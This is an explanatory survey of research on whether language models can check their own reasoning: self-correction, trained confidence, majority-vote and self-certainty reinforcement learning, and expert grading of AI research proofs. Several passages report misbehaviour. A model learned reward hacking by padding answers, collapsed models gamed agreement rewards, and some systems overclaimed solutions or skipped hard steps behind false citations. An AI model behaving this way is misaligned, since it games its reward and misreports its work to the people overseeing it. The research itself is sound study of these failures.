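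SymPy can recompute algebra and standard integrals, but it can't handle general tensor calculations or advanced path integrals, so the checker sometimes marked down correct steps it couldn't verify. SymPy also can't check whether an equation describes the right physical situation. *Physics Supernova* (2025), a system for olympiad problems, reviews its answers in ordinary language because there is no reliable automatic check for derivations that start from a situation described in words.

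### Reconsidering an answer without new information

If a model can find its own mistakes, asking it to review its answer should make it more accurate. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, tested this by having models answer, look for problems in the answer and then answer again. These are the accuracies on GSM8K:

| Model | First answer | After one review | After two reviews |
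|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 95.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 91.5% | 88.0% | 90.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 75.9% | 75.1% | 74.7% |
| Llama 2 70B | 62.0% | 43.5% | 36.5% |

When asked to check its own solutions, GPT-3.5 kept its answer in about three-quarters of cases. When it did change an answer, it was more likely to change a right answer to a wrong one than the reverse. Earlier studies had reported gains because they used the answer key to stop the checking once the answer was right, which prevented the model from replacing a right answer. Under that rule, GPT-3.5's accuracy rose to 84.3%.

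The comparison should also account for the number of responses each method uses. With nine responses per problem, debate among several copies of GPT-3.5 reached 83.0% accuracy, while simple voting among nine independent samples reached 88.2%.

*On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2024) reports separately how often GPT-4 accepted wrong solutions and how often it rejected correct ones, using puzzles that a program can check. Game of 24 requires combining four numbers to make 24. Graph colouring requires colouring points so that no two linked points share a colour. Blocksworld requires a plan for stacking blocks, and Mystery Blocksworld is the same task disguised with unrelated names. The last column gives the precision of GPT-4's verdicts, calculated from the paper's counts.

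| Task | Solutions that were right | Right ones rejected | Wrong ones accepted | Right among those accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 25% | 21% | 10% | 72% |
| Blocksworld | 31% | 15% | 19% | 67% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 21% | 97% | 0.5% | 60% |
| Graph colouring | 24% | 96% | 7% | 17% |

In graph colouring, GPT-4 accepted a larger share of the wrong solutions than of the right ones, so a solution it accepted was less likely to be right than one picked at random. The 60% figure for Mystery Blocksworld is based on only five accepted plans.

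GPT-4 could often produce a correct solution but not recognise it. When it revised its solutions until it accepted one or ran out of attempts, accuracy fell from 5% to 3% in Game of 24, from 16% to 2% in graph colouring and from 4% to 0% in Mystery Blocksworld, but rose from 40% to 55% in Blocksworld. When a program checked the solutions instead and GPT-4 sampled repeatedly without any feedback, accuracy within 15 attempts reached 28% in Game of 24, 40% in graph colouring, 9% in Mystery Blocksworld and 68% in Blocksworld.

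This contradicts the common intuition that checking is easier than solving. The intuition comes from problems like graph colouring, where finding a valid colouring may take a very long search but checking one only requires comparing the colours at the two ends of every link. A model benefits from this difference only if it makes those comparisons correctly, and GPT-4 instead referred to links that didn't exist and misstated the colours of points.

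Some problems have no such shortcut. Substituting $x = 2$ into $x^2 = 2x$ confirms that 2 is a solution but doesn't reveal that 0 is also a solution. If a solution misreads a diagram, the checker has to reread the diagram to notice, and that may be the hardest part of the problem. Kadavath and colleagues found that models' verdicts on their own answers improved faster than the answers themselves as the models grew, but they tested trivia, arithmetic and short programs as well as word problems, so the result may not carry over to long derivations.

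### Planted errors and natural ones

Developers have since trained models with reinforcement learning to reason at length, and these models often interrupt themselves to fix a mistake. Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, tested how well they do it. They let a model write the first 100 tokens of a solution, had another model insert an error, such as a misplaced decimal point, and then let the first model continue as if it had written the error itself. The table shows how often the final answer was right for five of the seven models:

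| Model | GSM8K, no error planted | GSM8K, error planted | MATH-500, no error planted | MATH-500, error planted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | 90.8% | 12.1% | 57.8% | 25.4% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 95.1% | 41.8% | 85.1% | 54.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.4% | 43.1% | 75.0% | 52.2% |
| QwQ 32B Preview (reasoning) | 95.2% | 66.4% | 85.5% | 61.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 96.4% | 89.3% | 91.9% | 90.0% |

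DeepSeek-R1 recovered from almost every planted error. QwQ recovered much less often on GSM8K when it had to continue a solution begun by another model, and only 24.0% of its answers were right. Its self-checking evidently depended on starting the solution in its own style.

*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) separates cases in which the model explicitly corrects an error planted in its reasoning from those in which it silently ignores the error and still reaches the right answer. In the second kind of case, the final answer didn't depend on the written reasoning, so a right answer doesn't show that the model reviewed the reasoning and noticed the error.

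Planted errors may also be unusually easy to find. In one of Silver and colleagues' examples, overtime pay in the problem is 1.2 times the normal rate, but the altered solution uses 1.5. The model can correct this by rereading the problem. If a mistake comes from the model's own misunderstanding of the problem, the model may reread it and still see no contradiction.

Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, asked whether models fail to correct errors because they lack the knowledge or because they don't use it. Tsui placed the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own answer, and calculated

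$$\text{blind spot} = 1 - \frac{\text{accuracy when the error is the model's own}}{\text{accuracy when the error is the user's}}.$$

Tsui measures a model's blind spot as the percentage drop in its correction rate when the errors are its own instead of the user's. A model that corrects 60% of the user's errors but only 20% of its own has a blind spot of 67%. The average for 14 models without special reasoning training was 64.5%. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%, so the models often had the knowledge to correct themselves. Tsui traces the problem to training data. In typical collections of example conversations, more than half of the responses contain no word that signals a correction, such as "wait" or "however", while responses written by reasoning models often contain dozens.

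The result was very different for mistakes the models had made on their own. When Tsui presented these as someone else's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. The models probably couldn't recognise most of the rest, whoever had made them. Planted errors therefore make self-correction look much more effective than it is on natural errors.

Training models on planted errors doesn't seem to teach them to correct their own errors. Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, trained models to recognise and repair inserted mistakes, and found no significant improvement even on simple tasks. The models often flagged an error of their own and then repeated it. Finding the error may still be the main obstacle in other settings, as the title of *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (2023) suggests.

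Every solution in these planted-error tests contains an error, so the tests don't measure how often a model would abandon a correct step, and a model that doubted everything could score well. The TPBench results are a better guide to how reasoning models judge their own natural errors. In those results, self-grading barely improved on a single attempt.

Current models still tend to prefer their own output to better work by people, according to *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026) by the research group Epoch AI. The group tested six recent models, including Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, on tasks drawn from its own work. The models may be lenient toward familiar text, or they may judge by the same mistaken standards they used when writing. Tsui's results suggest that both happen. Hiding the author's identity should reduce leniency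 but not correct mistaken standards.

### Training a model to predict its own accuracy

Researchers can train a model on a record of its successes and failures instead of asking it for a verdict. Kadavath and colleagues trained one to predict, before answering, whether it would get a question right. When trained only on trivia, the model separated questions it could answer from those it couldn't with an AUROC of 0.86 on new trivia questions, but only 0.62 on GSM8K. Adding training on arithmetic, programming and a word-prediction task raised the GSM8K figure to 0.75.

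In *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) examined what models learn from such training. They tested ten open-weight models on multiple-choice questions about science, medicine and arithmetic, which the models answered without reasoning. Before training, the models' stated confidence had a correlation of 0.04 with their accuracy. After training, a probe's predictions had a correlation of 0.73 with accuracy on topics left out of the training.

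The researchers then compared the predictions with two quantities. A model's accuracy on a question is the probability it gives to the right option. Its output consistency measures how concentrated its probabilities are on any option, right or wrong:

$$\text{consistency} = 1 - \frac{H(p)}{\log M},$$

where $H(p)$ is the entropy of the probabilities and $M$ the number of options. If a model gives a wrong option a probability of 0.97 and the other three 0.01 each, its accuracy is 0.01 but its consistency is 0.88. The agreement rate across many samples would be 0.97.

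On medical questions, the predictions of Qwen3.5-9B correlated more strongly with consistency (0.94) than with accuracy (0.81). They were far too high on many questions that the model reliably got wrong, and they never fell below chance (25%). On arithmetic, the predictions correlated more strongly with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84).

The arithmetic test questions closely resembled the training questions, while the medical ones came from different specialties than those used in training. To test whether this explained the difference, Yax and colleagues tested each trained model on questions from every subject. The predictions of models trained on arithmetic tracked accuracy on arithmetic questions but consistency on science and medical questions. Across all 38,581 test questions, predictions tracked accuracy less and consistency more as the questions became less similar to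 the training data.

The models had apparently learned to recognise kinds of question on which they had done well or badly, which helped only on similar questions. They had apparently also learned to estimate how consistently they would give the same answer, which worked in every subject but couldn't distinguish a consistent wrong answer from a consistent right one. On unfamiliar questions, then, the trained confidence mostly reproduces what repeated sampling would show, with less computation.

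Yax and colleagues suggest that errors made with high consistency may be undetectable from inside a model, because a falsehood learned from the training text can produce the same internal signal as a truth. Their experiments don't establish this in general, because the models were small and none of them reasoned before answering. A model that works through a problem may reach a result that contradicts something else it has learned, as in the example of the point (6, 0), where a simple substitution exposes the faulty algebra.

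## What happens when models are trained on their own agreement

A check can lose its value once a model learns to pass it. The models in the earlier experiments were not rewarded for agreeing with themselves. In reinforcement learning, a program gives a model's answers a score, called a reward, and adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The reward usually depends on an answer key. Several research groups have replaced the key with the model's own majority answer, which tests whether agreement is still a sign of correctness when it is rewarded.

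### How a wrong majority grows

The model answers a question many times. The training program takes the most common answer as the label, gives a reward of 1 to every answer that matches it and 0 to the rest, and updates the model. It then repeats this with new answers from the updated model.

Suppose the right answer to a question is 17, but the model gives 19 in 45% of its samples, 17 in 35% and various other answers in the remaining 20%. If each round of training doubles the odds of the rewarded answer, the probabilities change as follows:

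| Rounds of training | Wrong answer, 19 | Right answer, 17 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45% | 35% |
| 1 | 62% | 24% |
| 2 | 77% | 15% |
| 3 | 87% | 8% |
| 5 | 96% | 2% |

After five rounds of training, the model almost always gives the same wrong answer. Chance matters most at the start. With 64 samples, the right answer, 17, would win the first vote a little under one time in five. If it did, a single round would put it ahead by 52% to 33%, and later rounds would usually reinforce it.

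Developers often add a penalty for moving too far from the original model. Cordero-Encinar and Duncan show that the best policy under such a penalty gives answer $a$ the probability

$$p'(a) \propto p(a)\,e^{r(a)/\beta},$$

where $p(a)$ is its original probability, $r(a)$ its reward and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty. Training thus multiplies the odds of the majority answer by $e^{1/\beta}$, whether or not that answer is right. Without a penalty, the most probable answer's probability goes to 1, as *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that the share of wrong majorities rises sharply with difficulty, so this loop entrenches the most errors on hard problems.

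### Gains from majority-vote rewards

Despite this risk, majority-vote rewards can raise accuracy a great deal. Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, trained models on the questions of each benchmark without showing them the answers. They drew 64 samples per question for the vote and used 32 of them for the update. The table gives the accuracy of single samples before and after training for five of their models:

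| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 7.7% → 15.8% | 28.6% → 48.9% | 32.7% → 73.0% | 24.9% → 26.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9% → 40.2% | 35.6% → 68.1% | 46.7% → 83.4% | 29.1% → 27.7% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 7.9% → 24.0% | 32.6% → 59.3% | 55.8% → 83.2% | 33.2% → 37.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.6% → 10.0% | 23.3% → 32.3% | 48.6% → 63.7% | 30.8% → 34.1% |
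| Qwen3-8B, reasoning off | 26.9% → 46.7% | 57.8% → 69.1% | 82.3% → 89.3% | 48.1% → 53.0% |

The gains in mathematics were large, and on MATH-500 the 7-billion-parameter model did almost as well as it did when trained on the true answers. The gains on GPQA, the science benchmark, were at most 4.9 points, and one model got slightly worse. Wrong answers match each other more often on GPQA than in mathematics, so they win the vote more easily.

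After training, the 1.5-billion-parameter model's single samples on AMC were more than 20 percentage points more accurate than its original majority vote. If training affected each question separately, it could only move accuracy toward that of the original vote, so what the model learned on some questions must have helped it with others. Such transfer can also do harm. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports AMC problems on which the original majority was right but accuracy fell during training, and attributes the drop to repeated rewards for wrong majorities.

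Zuo and colleagues attribute their success partly to the fact that wrong answers often differ from one another. On AIME 2024, only 37% of the majority answers first used as labels for Qwen2.5-Math-7B were right, but 92% of the rewards were. If the label is 19 and the correct answer is 17, a sample with the answer 25 still correctly gets no reward. The 92% figure overstates how informative the reward is. The model answered only about 13% of samples correctly before training, so giving every sample a reward of zero would be right about 87% of the time and teach the model nothing.

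Some of the improvement probably has little to do with mathematics. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B solved 25.9% of the easiest MATH-500 problems but 36.3% of the medium-difficulty ones. Its responses to the easiest problems averaged 2,339 tokens, close to the limit of 3,072. After training, they averaged 624 tokens, and accuracy on these problems rose to 71.2%. The model may already have been able to solve many of them but failed to stop and state an answer. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that if reinforcement learning improves reasoning, the trained model should at least beat the original model with a few worked examples in its prompt, which require no training.

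### Rewarding confidence instead of agreement

Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, used self-certainty, the measure of confidence based on token probabilities, as the only reward. Their method, Intuitor, doesn't compare final answers at all. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on 7,500 mathematics problems and tested it on mathematics and on two programming benchmarks, LiveCodeBench and CRUXEval:

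| Reward | GSM8K | MATH-500 | LiveCodeBench | CRUXEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 67.3% | 54.4% | 9.3% | 23.6% |
| True answers | 82.6% | 63.6% | 8.5% | 34.1% |
| Majority answer | 82.0% | 63.6% | 8.6% | 29.9% |
| Self-certainty | 79.2% | 61.2% | 15.3% | 41.6% |

Rewarding confidence worked slightly less well than the other rewards in mathematics but better in programming, where the model began to write out its reasoning before its code. After only ten updates, the model scored 81.1% on GSM8K and 61.8% on MATH-500, and the remaining 48 updates did not improve its mathematics. This speed suggests that training mainly brought out abilities the model already had.

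After training, the model's self-certainty on MATH-500 was still higher for right answers than for wrong ones, and the separation was clearer than in the model trained on true answers. This result favours internal checks, but the training was short. Other runs failed. With the original settings, a 7-billion-parameter model would solve the problem it was given and then start on an unrelated one, and training made this worse. Zhao and colleagues had to simplify the prompt and lower the learning rate.

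Another experiment used a frozen copy of the original model to score confidence. After about 100 updates, the model in training learned to raise its score by adding an extra problem that was already solved. Its responses became much longer, and its accuracy collapsed. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means increasing the reward without doing the task better.

### When accuracy falls and agreement rises

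In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with majority-vote rewards for longer. Each update used 16 problems, with 32 sampled answers per problem. The problems came from one of three sets: DAPO (17,398 mostly competition problems), MATH (12,000) or AIME contests from 1983 to 2023 (919). They measured accuracy on newer contest problems that were not in the training data.

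On DAPO, the model rewarded for agreeing with itself at first gained accuracy as fast as the one trained on true answers. Its accuracy peaked after about 400 to 600 updates, at roughly twice the original model's, and then fell sharply, while the model trained on true answers kept improving. Just as accuracy began to collapse, the agreement reward jumped toward its maximum and the model's outputs moved abruptly away from those of the original model.

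After 1,200 updates, the model answered every problem with 1, accompanied by meaningless text. This maximizes the reward for agreement, because the model's answers always match. Perfect agreement from this model is therefore not evidence that an answer is right.

A model's reasoning can remain sound even when its final answers have become worthless. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a Qwen2.5-3B model that, after 846 updates on science questions, gave 0 as its final answer to every question. On a problem about dissolving sucrose in water, it correctly calculated a mass of 68.4 grams and then answered 0. Every sample gave the same final answer, so each received the full reward.

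### What brings on collapse and what delays it

Collapse depends on the training set. Shafayat and colleagues saw no collapse in ten passes through the AIME problems, while the model trained on MATH collapsed only after more than two passes. Accuracy also did not collapse when they trained on just the 30 problems of AIME 2024. The model settled on one answer to nearly every problem, so all its samples earned the same reward and it had nothing left to learn from.

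Peize Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, explains why the number of problems matters. All problems draw on the same model parameters, so an update that strengthens an answer to one problem also shifts the answers to others. With enough problems, a small shift that they share, such as a slight preference for answering 1, can grow faster than training on individual problems can correct it. In the theory, doubling the strength of this coupling cuts the number of problems needed for collapse to about a quarter. When Ding tested the idea on a small model, removing the shared direction of change prevented collapse, and restoring it brought collapse back.

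This account also helps explain why training on wrong majority answers can work for a while. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) examines whether the errors in vote-based rewards share a component across a batch of questions. Errors that push the model in unrelated directions partly cancel out, while any shared component accumulates.

Shafayat and colleagues tested three remedies:

- **Stopping early.** Accuracy peaked at about the same time on every test set, so a labelled sample of 1% of DAPO, about 174 problems, was enough to show when to stop.
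- **Fixed labels.** Taking the majority answers from the original model once, and never updating them, kept training stable and gave similar accuracy.
- **Easy problems.** Training on the easiest third of DAPO prevented collapse for three passes, or nearly 1,100 updates. Choosing the problems with the highest agreement worked as well as choosing them with an answer key.

Fixed labels stabilised training here, but a frozen judge of confidence made it fail in the experiment by Zhao and colleagues. This is probably because a frozen judge is easier to exploit. It scores any text, so the model can search for text that scores well. A fixed label rewards only one answer to each question, so a model that always answers 1 gets very little reward. But fixed labels retain every error in the original vote.

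Paraphrased questions can help too. In *Co-rewarding* (2025), majority-vote training on MATH eventually made the accuracy of three Qwen models' majority answers drop sharply, while a version that also used rephrased questions stayed stable. Other methods filter or correct the votes, sometimes with external tools, but the improvements can be modest. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that Qwen3-4B averaged 59.7% accuracy with its safeguards and 57.6% with ordinary majority-vote training.

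Wrong votes are not the only cause of collapse. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) found that using true labels to correct the training signal greatly reduced the problem, but Phi-4-mini still tended to collapse when no penalty kept it close to its original behaviour. A collapsed model can also be hard to rescue. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026) gradually changed how strongly training encouraged a model to explore different answers to 64 questions, and found that the model needed more encouragement to escape collapse than to avoid it.

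### The random-reward control

Higher accuracy after majority-vote training doesn't prove that the votes taught the model anything about which answers are right. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Spurious Rewards* by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which initially scored 49.4% on MATH-500, with several rewards, including some unrelated to correctness.

| What earned a reward | Change in accuracy, percentage points |
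|---|---|
| The true answer | +29.1 |
| The original model's majority answer | +27.1 |
| A majority answer known to be wrong | +24.1 |
| A coin toss | +21.4 |
| Any answer in the required box | +13.8 |

Rewarding answers by coin toss, which contains no information about the right answer, produced almost four-fifths of the gain from rewarding majority votes. The information in the votes can therefore account for at most the remaining 5.7 points. Rewarding true answers gained only 7.7 points more than the coin toss. On AIME 2025, whose problems were written after the model's training data was collected, true answers had a clear advantage, while the other rewards changed accuracy by −0.4 to +4.5 points.

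Part of the explanation is that Qwen2.5-Math-7B often works through mathematics by writing Python code, although it can't run the code. It did so in 65% of its answers before training and in about 90% or more afterwards. Answers with code were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for answers without it. More frequent use of code alone would have added about 8 points to accuracy if the share had risen to 90%. If it had risen to 100%, the increase would have been 11.5 points, which still leaves nearly half of the 21.4-point gain from random rewards to be explained by something else.

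A later version of *Spurious Rewards* points to clipping, a feature of the training algorithm that limits how far an update can change a token's probability. With a typical limit of 20%, a token with a probability of 1% can rise to 1.2%. For a token at 90%, the limit would be 108%, so it never takes effect. Random rewards can therefore strengthen whatever the model already tends to do, which helps if those tendencies are good.

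Another possibility is that the model's training data included the test problems. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete the text of 54.6% of MATH-500 problems when given the first 60%, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that meaningless rewards make the model retrieve memorised answers instead of reasoning.

Shao and colleagues found that random and deliberately wrong rewards did little for Llama and OLMo models or made them worse, but newer work shows that random rewards can also help models other than Qwen. In *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), random rewards raised an OLMo-2 model's accuracy from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%, even though the training questions were strings of random tokens. The gain was large only when the prompt still included an instruction to solve a mathematics problem. Qwen2.5-7B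 and Llama-3.1-8B showed the same pattern.

The outcome depends on the model and the training set-up, so each experiment needs its own control run with random rewards. Zhao and colleagues included one for Qwen2.5-3B, and the random rewards badly damaged the model. The gain from confidence rewards on that model is therefore better evidence that confidence is a useful signal than a similar gain on Qwen2.5-Math-7B would be.

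### Searching for the most coherent labels

A model can also label training examples by looking for a set of labels that fit together. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, call their method internal coherence maximization, or ICM. It scores a set of labels by

$$U = \alpha \sum_i \log P(y_i \mid x_i, \text{all other labelled examples}) - I,$$

where $y_i$ is the label for example $x_i$, $I$ counts logical contradictions and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two terms. The sum is high when the model can predict each label from the others. The search typically starts with eight random labels, then adds or changes one at a time and resolves the contradictions that result. It keeps changes that raise the score and, early on, also some that lower it, which helps it escape from a bad start.

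In one of the paper's examples, the model labels two pairs of statements as true or false. One pair is that lying is more harmless than honesty, and the reverse. The other is that cheating on software tests is more harmless than writing correct code, and the reverse. Exactly one statement in each pair must be true, so only four of the 16 possible sets of labels are logically consistent. Logical consistency doesn't determine which of those four is correct, but the model's knowledge of what "harmless" means favours the set in which honesty and correct code are more harmless.

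The researchers used the labels to train Llama models and compared the results with other sources of labels. These are the accuracies on test examples:

| Task | True labels | ICM | GPT-4o's majority answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge solutions to GSM8K problems | 78.1% | 77.0% | 75.1% |
| Judge answers about common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 92.0% | 90.9% | 81.9% |
| Choose the more helpful and harmless response (Alpaca) | 65.5% (labels from one person each) | 68.0% | 65.2% |
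| Guess the gender of a blog's author | 80.5% | 79.7% | 77.0% |

ICM scored within about a point of true labels on three tasks and beat ordinary human labels on the fourth. Contrast-consistent search, which relies on logical consistency alone, reached only 67% on the GSM8K task and 63% on TruthfulQA. Llama's training data isn't public, so it may have included some of the test questions.

Most of ICM's success came from mutual predictability. Removing the logic check made results only moderately worse on TruthfulQA, but on Alpaca the search then almost always gave every example the same label, which made the labels easy to predict but useless. Enforcing logical rules on GPT-4o-mini's forecasts didn't reliably improve them, perhaps because the rules didn't provide similar information about which forecast to change.

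ICM's mistakes are not random. When Wen and colleagues made equally accurate labels with randomly placed errors, those labels worked less well as examples for the model. They suspect ICM's labels better fit the model's own understanding of the task. If so, many of the remaining mistakes are consistent errors, which a search for coherence would tend to preserve.

ICM fails when the model is unlikely to apply the intended concept on its own. In one test, the correct answer was always the poem that mentioned the sun, but the instructions asked only which of two poems was better. ICM did no better than guessing. This result fits Qiu and colleagues' theory that coherence helps only if the pretrained model already approximates the right labels well.

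Wen and colleagues also used ICM to label 5,000 pairs of responses and train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. A separate reward model gave this assistant about the same average score as one trained with high-quality human labels. The ICM-trained assistant scored higher on conversation and safety but lower on mathematics and programming, where the researchers suspect the human labels were more accurate.

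## Internal verification in research mathematics, judged by experts

An AI system working on open problems can write far more proofs than mathematicians have time to read, so some developers have the system check its own proofs and pass on only those it accepts. In a few cases, experts have graded the accepted proofs, which directly measures how reliable such checks are in research.

### Aletheia and the Erdős problems

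Aletheia is a mathematics agent that Google DeepMind built on its Gemini Deep Think model. In a loop, the agent writes a candidate solution, a verifier that reads ordinary mathematical prose checks it for errors, and the agent revises the solution or starts again. If the verifier never approves a solution, Aletheia can finish without giving one.

*Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of running the agent on the problems of Paul Erdős, a prolific twentieth-century mathematician. Thomas Bloom's website collects these problems and listed 700 of them as open in December 2025.

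| Outcome | Problems |
|---|---|
| Given to Aletheia | 700 |
| Answer passed the internal verifier | 212 |
| Graders could settle whether the answer was right | 200 |
| Proof fundamentally flawed | 137 |
| Proof correct, but not for the problem Erdős intended | 50 |
| Proof correct for the intended problem | 13 |

The other 12 answers were ambiguous, some because the question was open-ended. Coverage was 30%. Precision was 31.5% if any correct proof counts and 6.5% if the proof has to answer the intended question.

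Nobody knows how many correct answers the verifier rejected. If it rejected none, about 9% of Aletheia's attempts at the 700 problems were correct before filtering, and the verifier raised that share by a factor of about three and a half. If it rejected some, the improvement was smaller. In either case, most of the approved proofs were wrong.

Most of the mathematicians who graded the first round were not experts in the relevant field, and they worked quickly to narrow the pool to 27 candidates for the specialists. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that this may have made the early judgments noisier. Some of the 137 proofs may therefore have been better than their grades.

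The 13 successes were also more modest than they sound. For five of the problems, Aletheia found an existing solution in the literature, and its correct solutions to three more turned out to have been published before. It solved two of the remaining five outright and three in part, and the experts thought none of these results would make a research paper by itself. The team had counted nine apparently new solutions before it searched the literature properly.

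### Correct proofs of the wrong statement

Of the 63 correct proofs, 50 answered a question that Erdős had not meant to ask. Looking harder for errors in the reasoning does not fix this, because the proofs are correct.

Most of these cases came from terms with more than one meaning. For example, the convolution of two functions $f$ and $g$ at a number $n$ is a sum of products $f(a)g(b)$, taken over pairs with $a + b = n$ in one version and $ab = n$ in another. With positive whole numbers and $n = 6$, the first sum has five terms and the second has four, so a theorem about one version doesn't apply to the other. Bloom's site explains its conventions, but the researchers had not given Aletheia those explanations. If the verifier and the solver use the same wrong definition, the verifier won't catch the error.

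Some of the problem statements were flawed. Aletheia correctly solved a nontrivial version of problem 75, which the website had copied accurately from one of Erdős's papers, but outside experts then pointed out that the wording in that paper was flawed. Other statements were too easy because they had lost a condition in transcription. The team spent longer working out what a problem meant and whether someone had already solved it than checking the proofs.

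Formal proof checkers such as Lean don't remove this difficulty, because they only check a proof against the statement they are given. In October 2026 OpenAI published results on 372 open problems, out of about 4,000 it had posed to a model. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, report that 42% of the results had complete Lean certificates, but that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. Within days of the release, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs, and 14 others had needed repairs. At least 17 of the 372 results, or just under 5%, therefore had errors, and the true share could be higher because readers had had so little time to check them.

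### Six answers to ten problems

Results from First Proof look much better. The project, run by mathematicians, uses research problems that its contributors have solved but not published, so a model can't look up the solutions. The first batch, in February 2026, had ten problems with known proofs of at most five pages, and anyone could spend a week on them. Aletheia answered six and gave no solution to the other four. Feng, Jung and colleagues (2026) report in *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously* that a majority of experts accepted each of the six solutions, with disagreement only on problem 8.

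Declining to answer seems to have helped. According to Scientific American, when the organisers tried AI models on the same problems, the models produced confident proofs of all ten, but only two were correct. A nearly identical proof already existed for one of those two.

If each answer Aletheia approved had a 31.5% chance of being correct, as in the Erdős study, all six answers would be correct only about once in a thousand attempts. Luck is therefore a poor explanation of the difference, and the choice of problems is a better one. Every First Proof problem came from a mathematician who had recently proved the result and could state it precisely, whereas an Erdős problem may have no short solution or may be stated incorrectly. Harder problems lower precision even with the same verifier. The agent may also have improved between December and February.

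With only six answers, the 95% confidence interval for the precision runs from 54% to 100%. "Six out of six" also means only that at least one of Aletheia's two versions, A and B, had an acceptable proof of each answered problem. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (Sun, 2026) lists proofs from both versions. Nine of the ten it uses are valid, but version A's proof of problem 7 is flawed.

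When Aletheia gave no answer, that did not reliably mean the problem was too hard to solve, either. It left problems 4 and 6 unanswered, but Sun notes that mathematicians reached a consensus that OpenAI's proofs of both were correct. OpenAI's proof of problem 2 was flawed, while both versions of Aletheia solved that problem.

The verdicts on Aletheia come from a paper by its developers, as First Proof didn't grade this batch, although the developers did publish the raw prompts and outputs. More generally, the Harvard Mathematics Department says some of the solutions people sent in were nearly impossible to vet, and it was sometimes hard to tell how much of the work a mathematician had done.

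### The second batch, with referees

For the second batch, in June 2026, the organisers ran every system themselves and recruited about 30 expert referees. Harvard FAS reports that they also turned down offers to test companies' internal models. Aletheia was not among the four systems tested. Three of the four were harnesses, programs that call one or more models many times to plan, write and check a solution. The fourth was a single query to OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro.

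*First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) used ten problems, each with a known proof of at most eight pages. Contributors first tried their problems on several strong models, none of which solved any of the ten. This screening made the batch harder than a random selection of short research problems.

At least two referees read each solution without knowing which system had written it. They rated it essentially flawless, in need of minor revisions, in need of major revisions, or fit for rejection. The first two grades counted as a pass. An error counted as minor if the referee would trust a mathematician in the field to fix it without anyone checking the fix. Seven of the ten problems received at least one passing solution.

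The referees noticed that the systems often worked through routine steps in great detail and then skipped the hardest one, saying that it followed from "standard arguments" or citing a paper that didn't contain the result. Such proofs would be hard for an internal verifier to judge too. If it judged by the general care of the writing, the detailed routine steps would count in the proof's favor even though the hardest step was missing.

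This batch provides little evidence about whether systems decline to answer, because they submitted 39 of a possible 40 solutions. ProofCouncil, an academic harness, missed problem 6 because its connection to OpenAI's models kept timing out. *ProofCouncil* (2026) reports passing grades on six problems and rejections on two, but its analysis covers only nine of the ten problems. First Proof's later comparison implies seven passes in total, which would fit if the remaining problem also passed.

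Technical faults can distort internal verdicts. *Viva La Vida* (2026) describes a run in which a model wrongly declared that it had solved a problem, and three verifiers from different companies appeared to reject the proof unanimously. Two had found real mathematical errors, but the third had returned a connection error, which the software stored as a rejection. This proof deserved rejection, but a connection error stored this way would also count against a correct proof.

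A system's own count of its successes can also be higher than the experts' count. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a harness called Ansatz, whose internal verifier accepted complete solutions to nine of the ten second-batch problems. The four refereed systems together had passed expert review on only seven. Ansatz may have solved more because some of its searches ran longer, but the researchers say that their figures differ from expert validation.

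### When a wrong proof costs points

The third batch, in October 2026, gave systems a reason to withhold solutions that might be wrong. According to *From Solvers to Research* (2026), incorrect solutions could receive negative scores for correctness, while a blank answer or an openly partial result received zero. The ten problems now had known solutions of up to twelve pages. Each system had 24 hours and no human help, and thirty reviewers graded the anonymised proofs.

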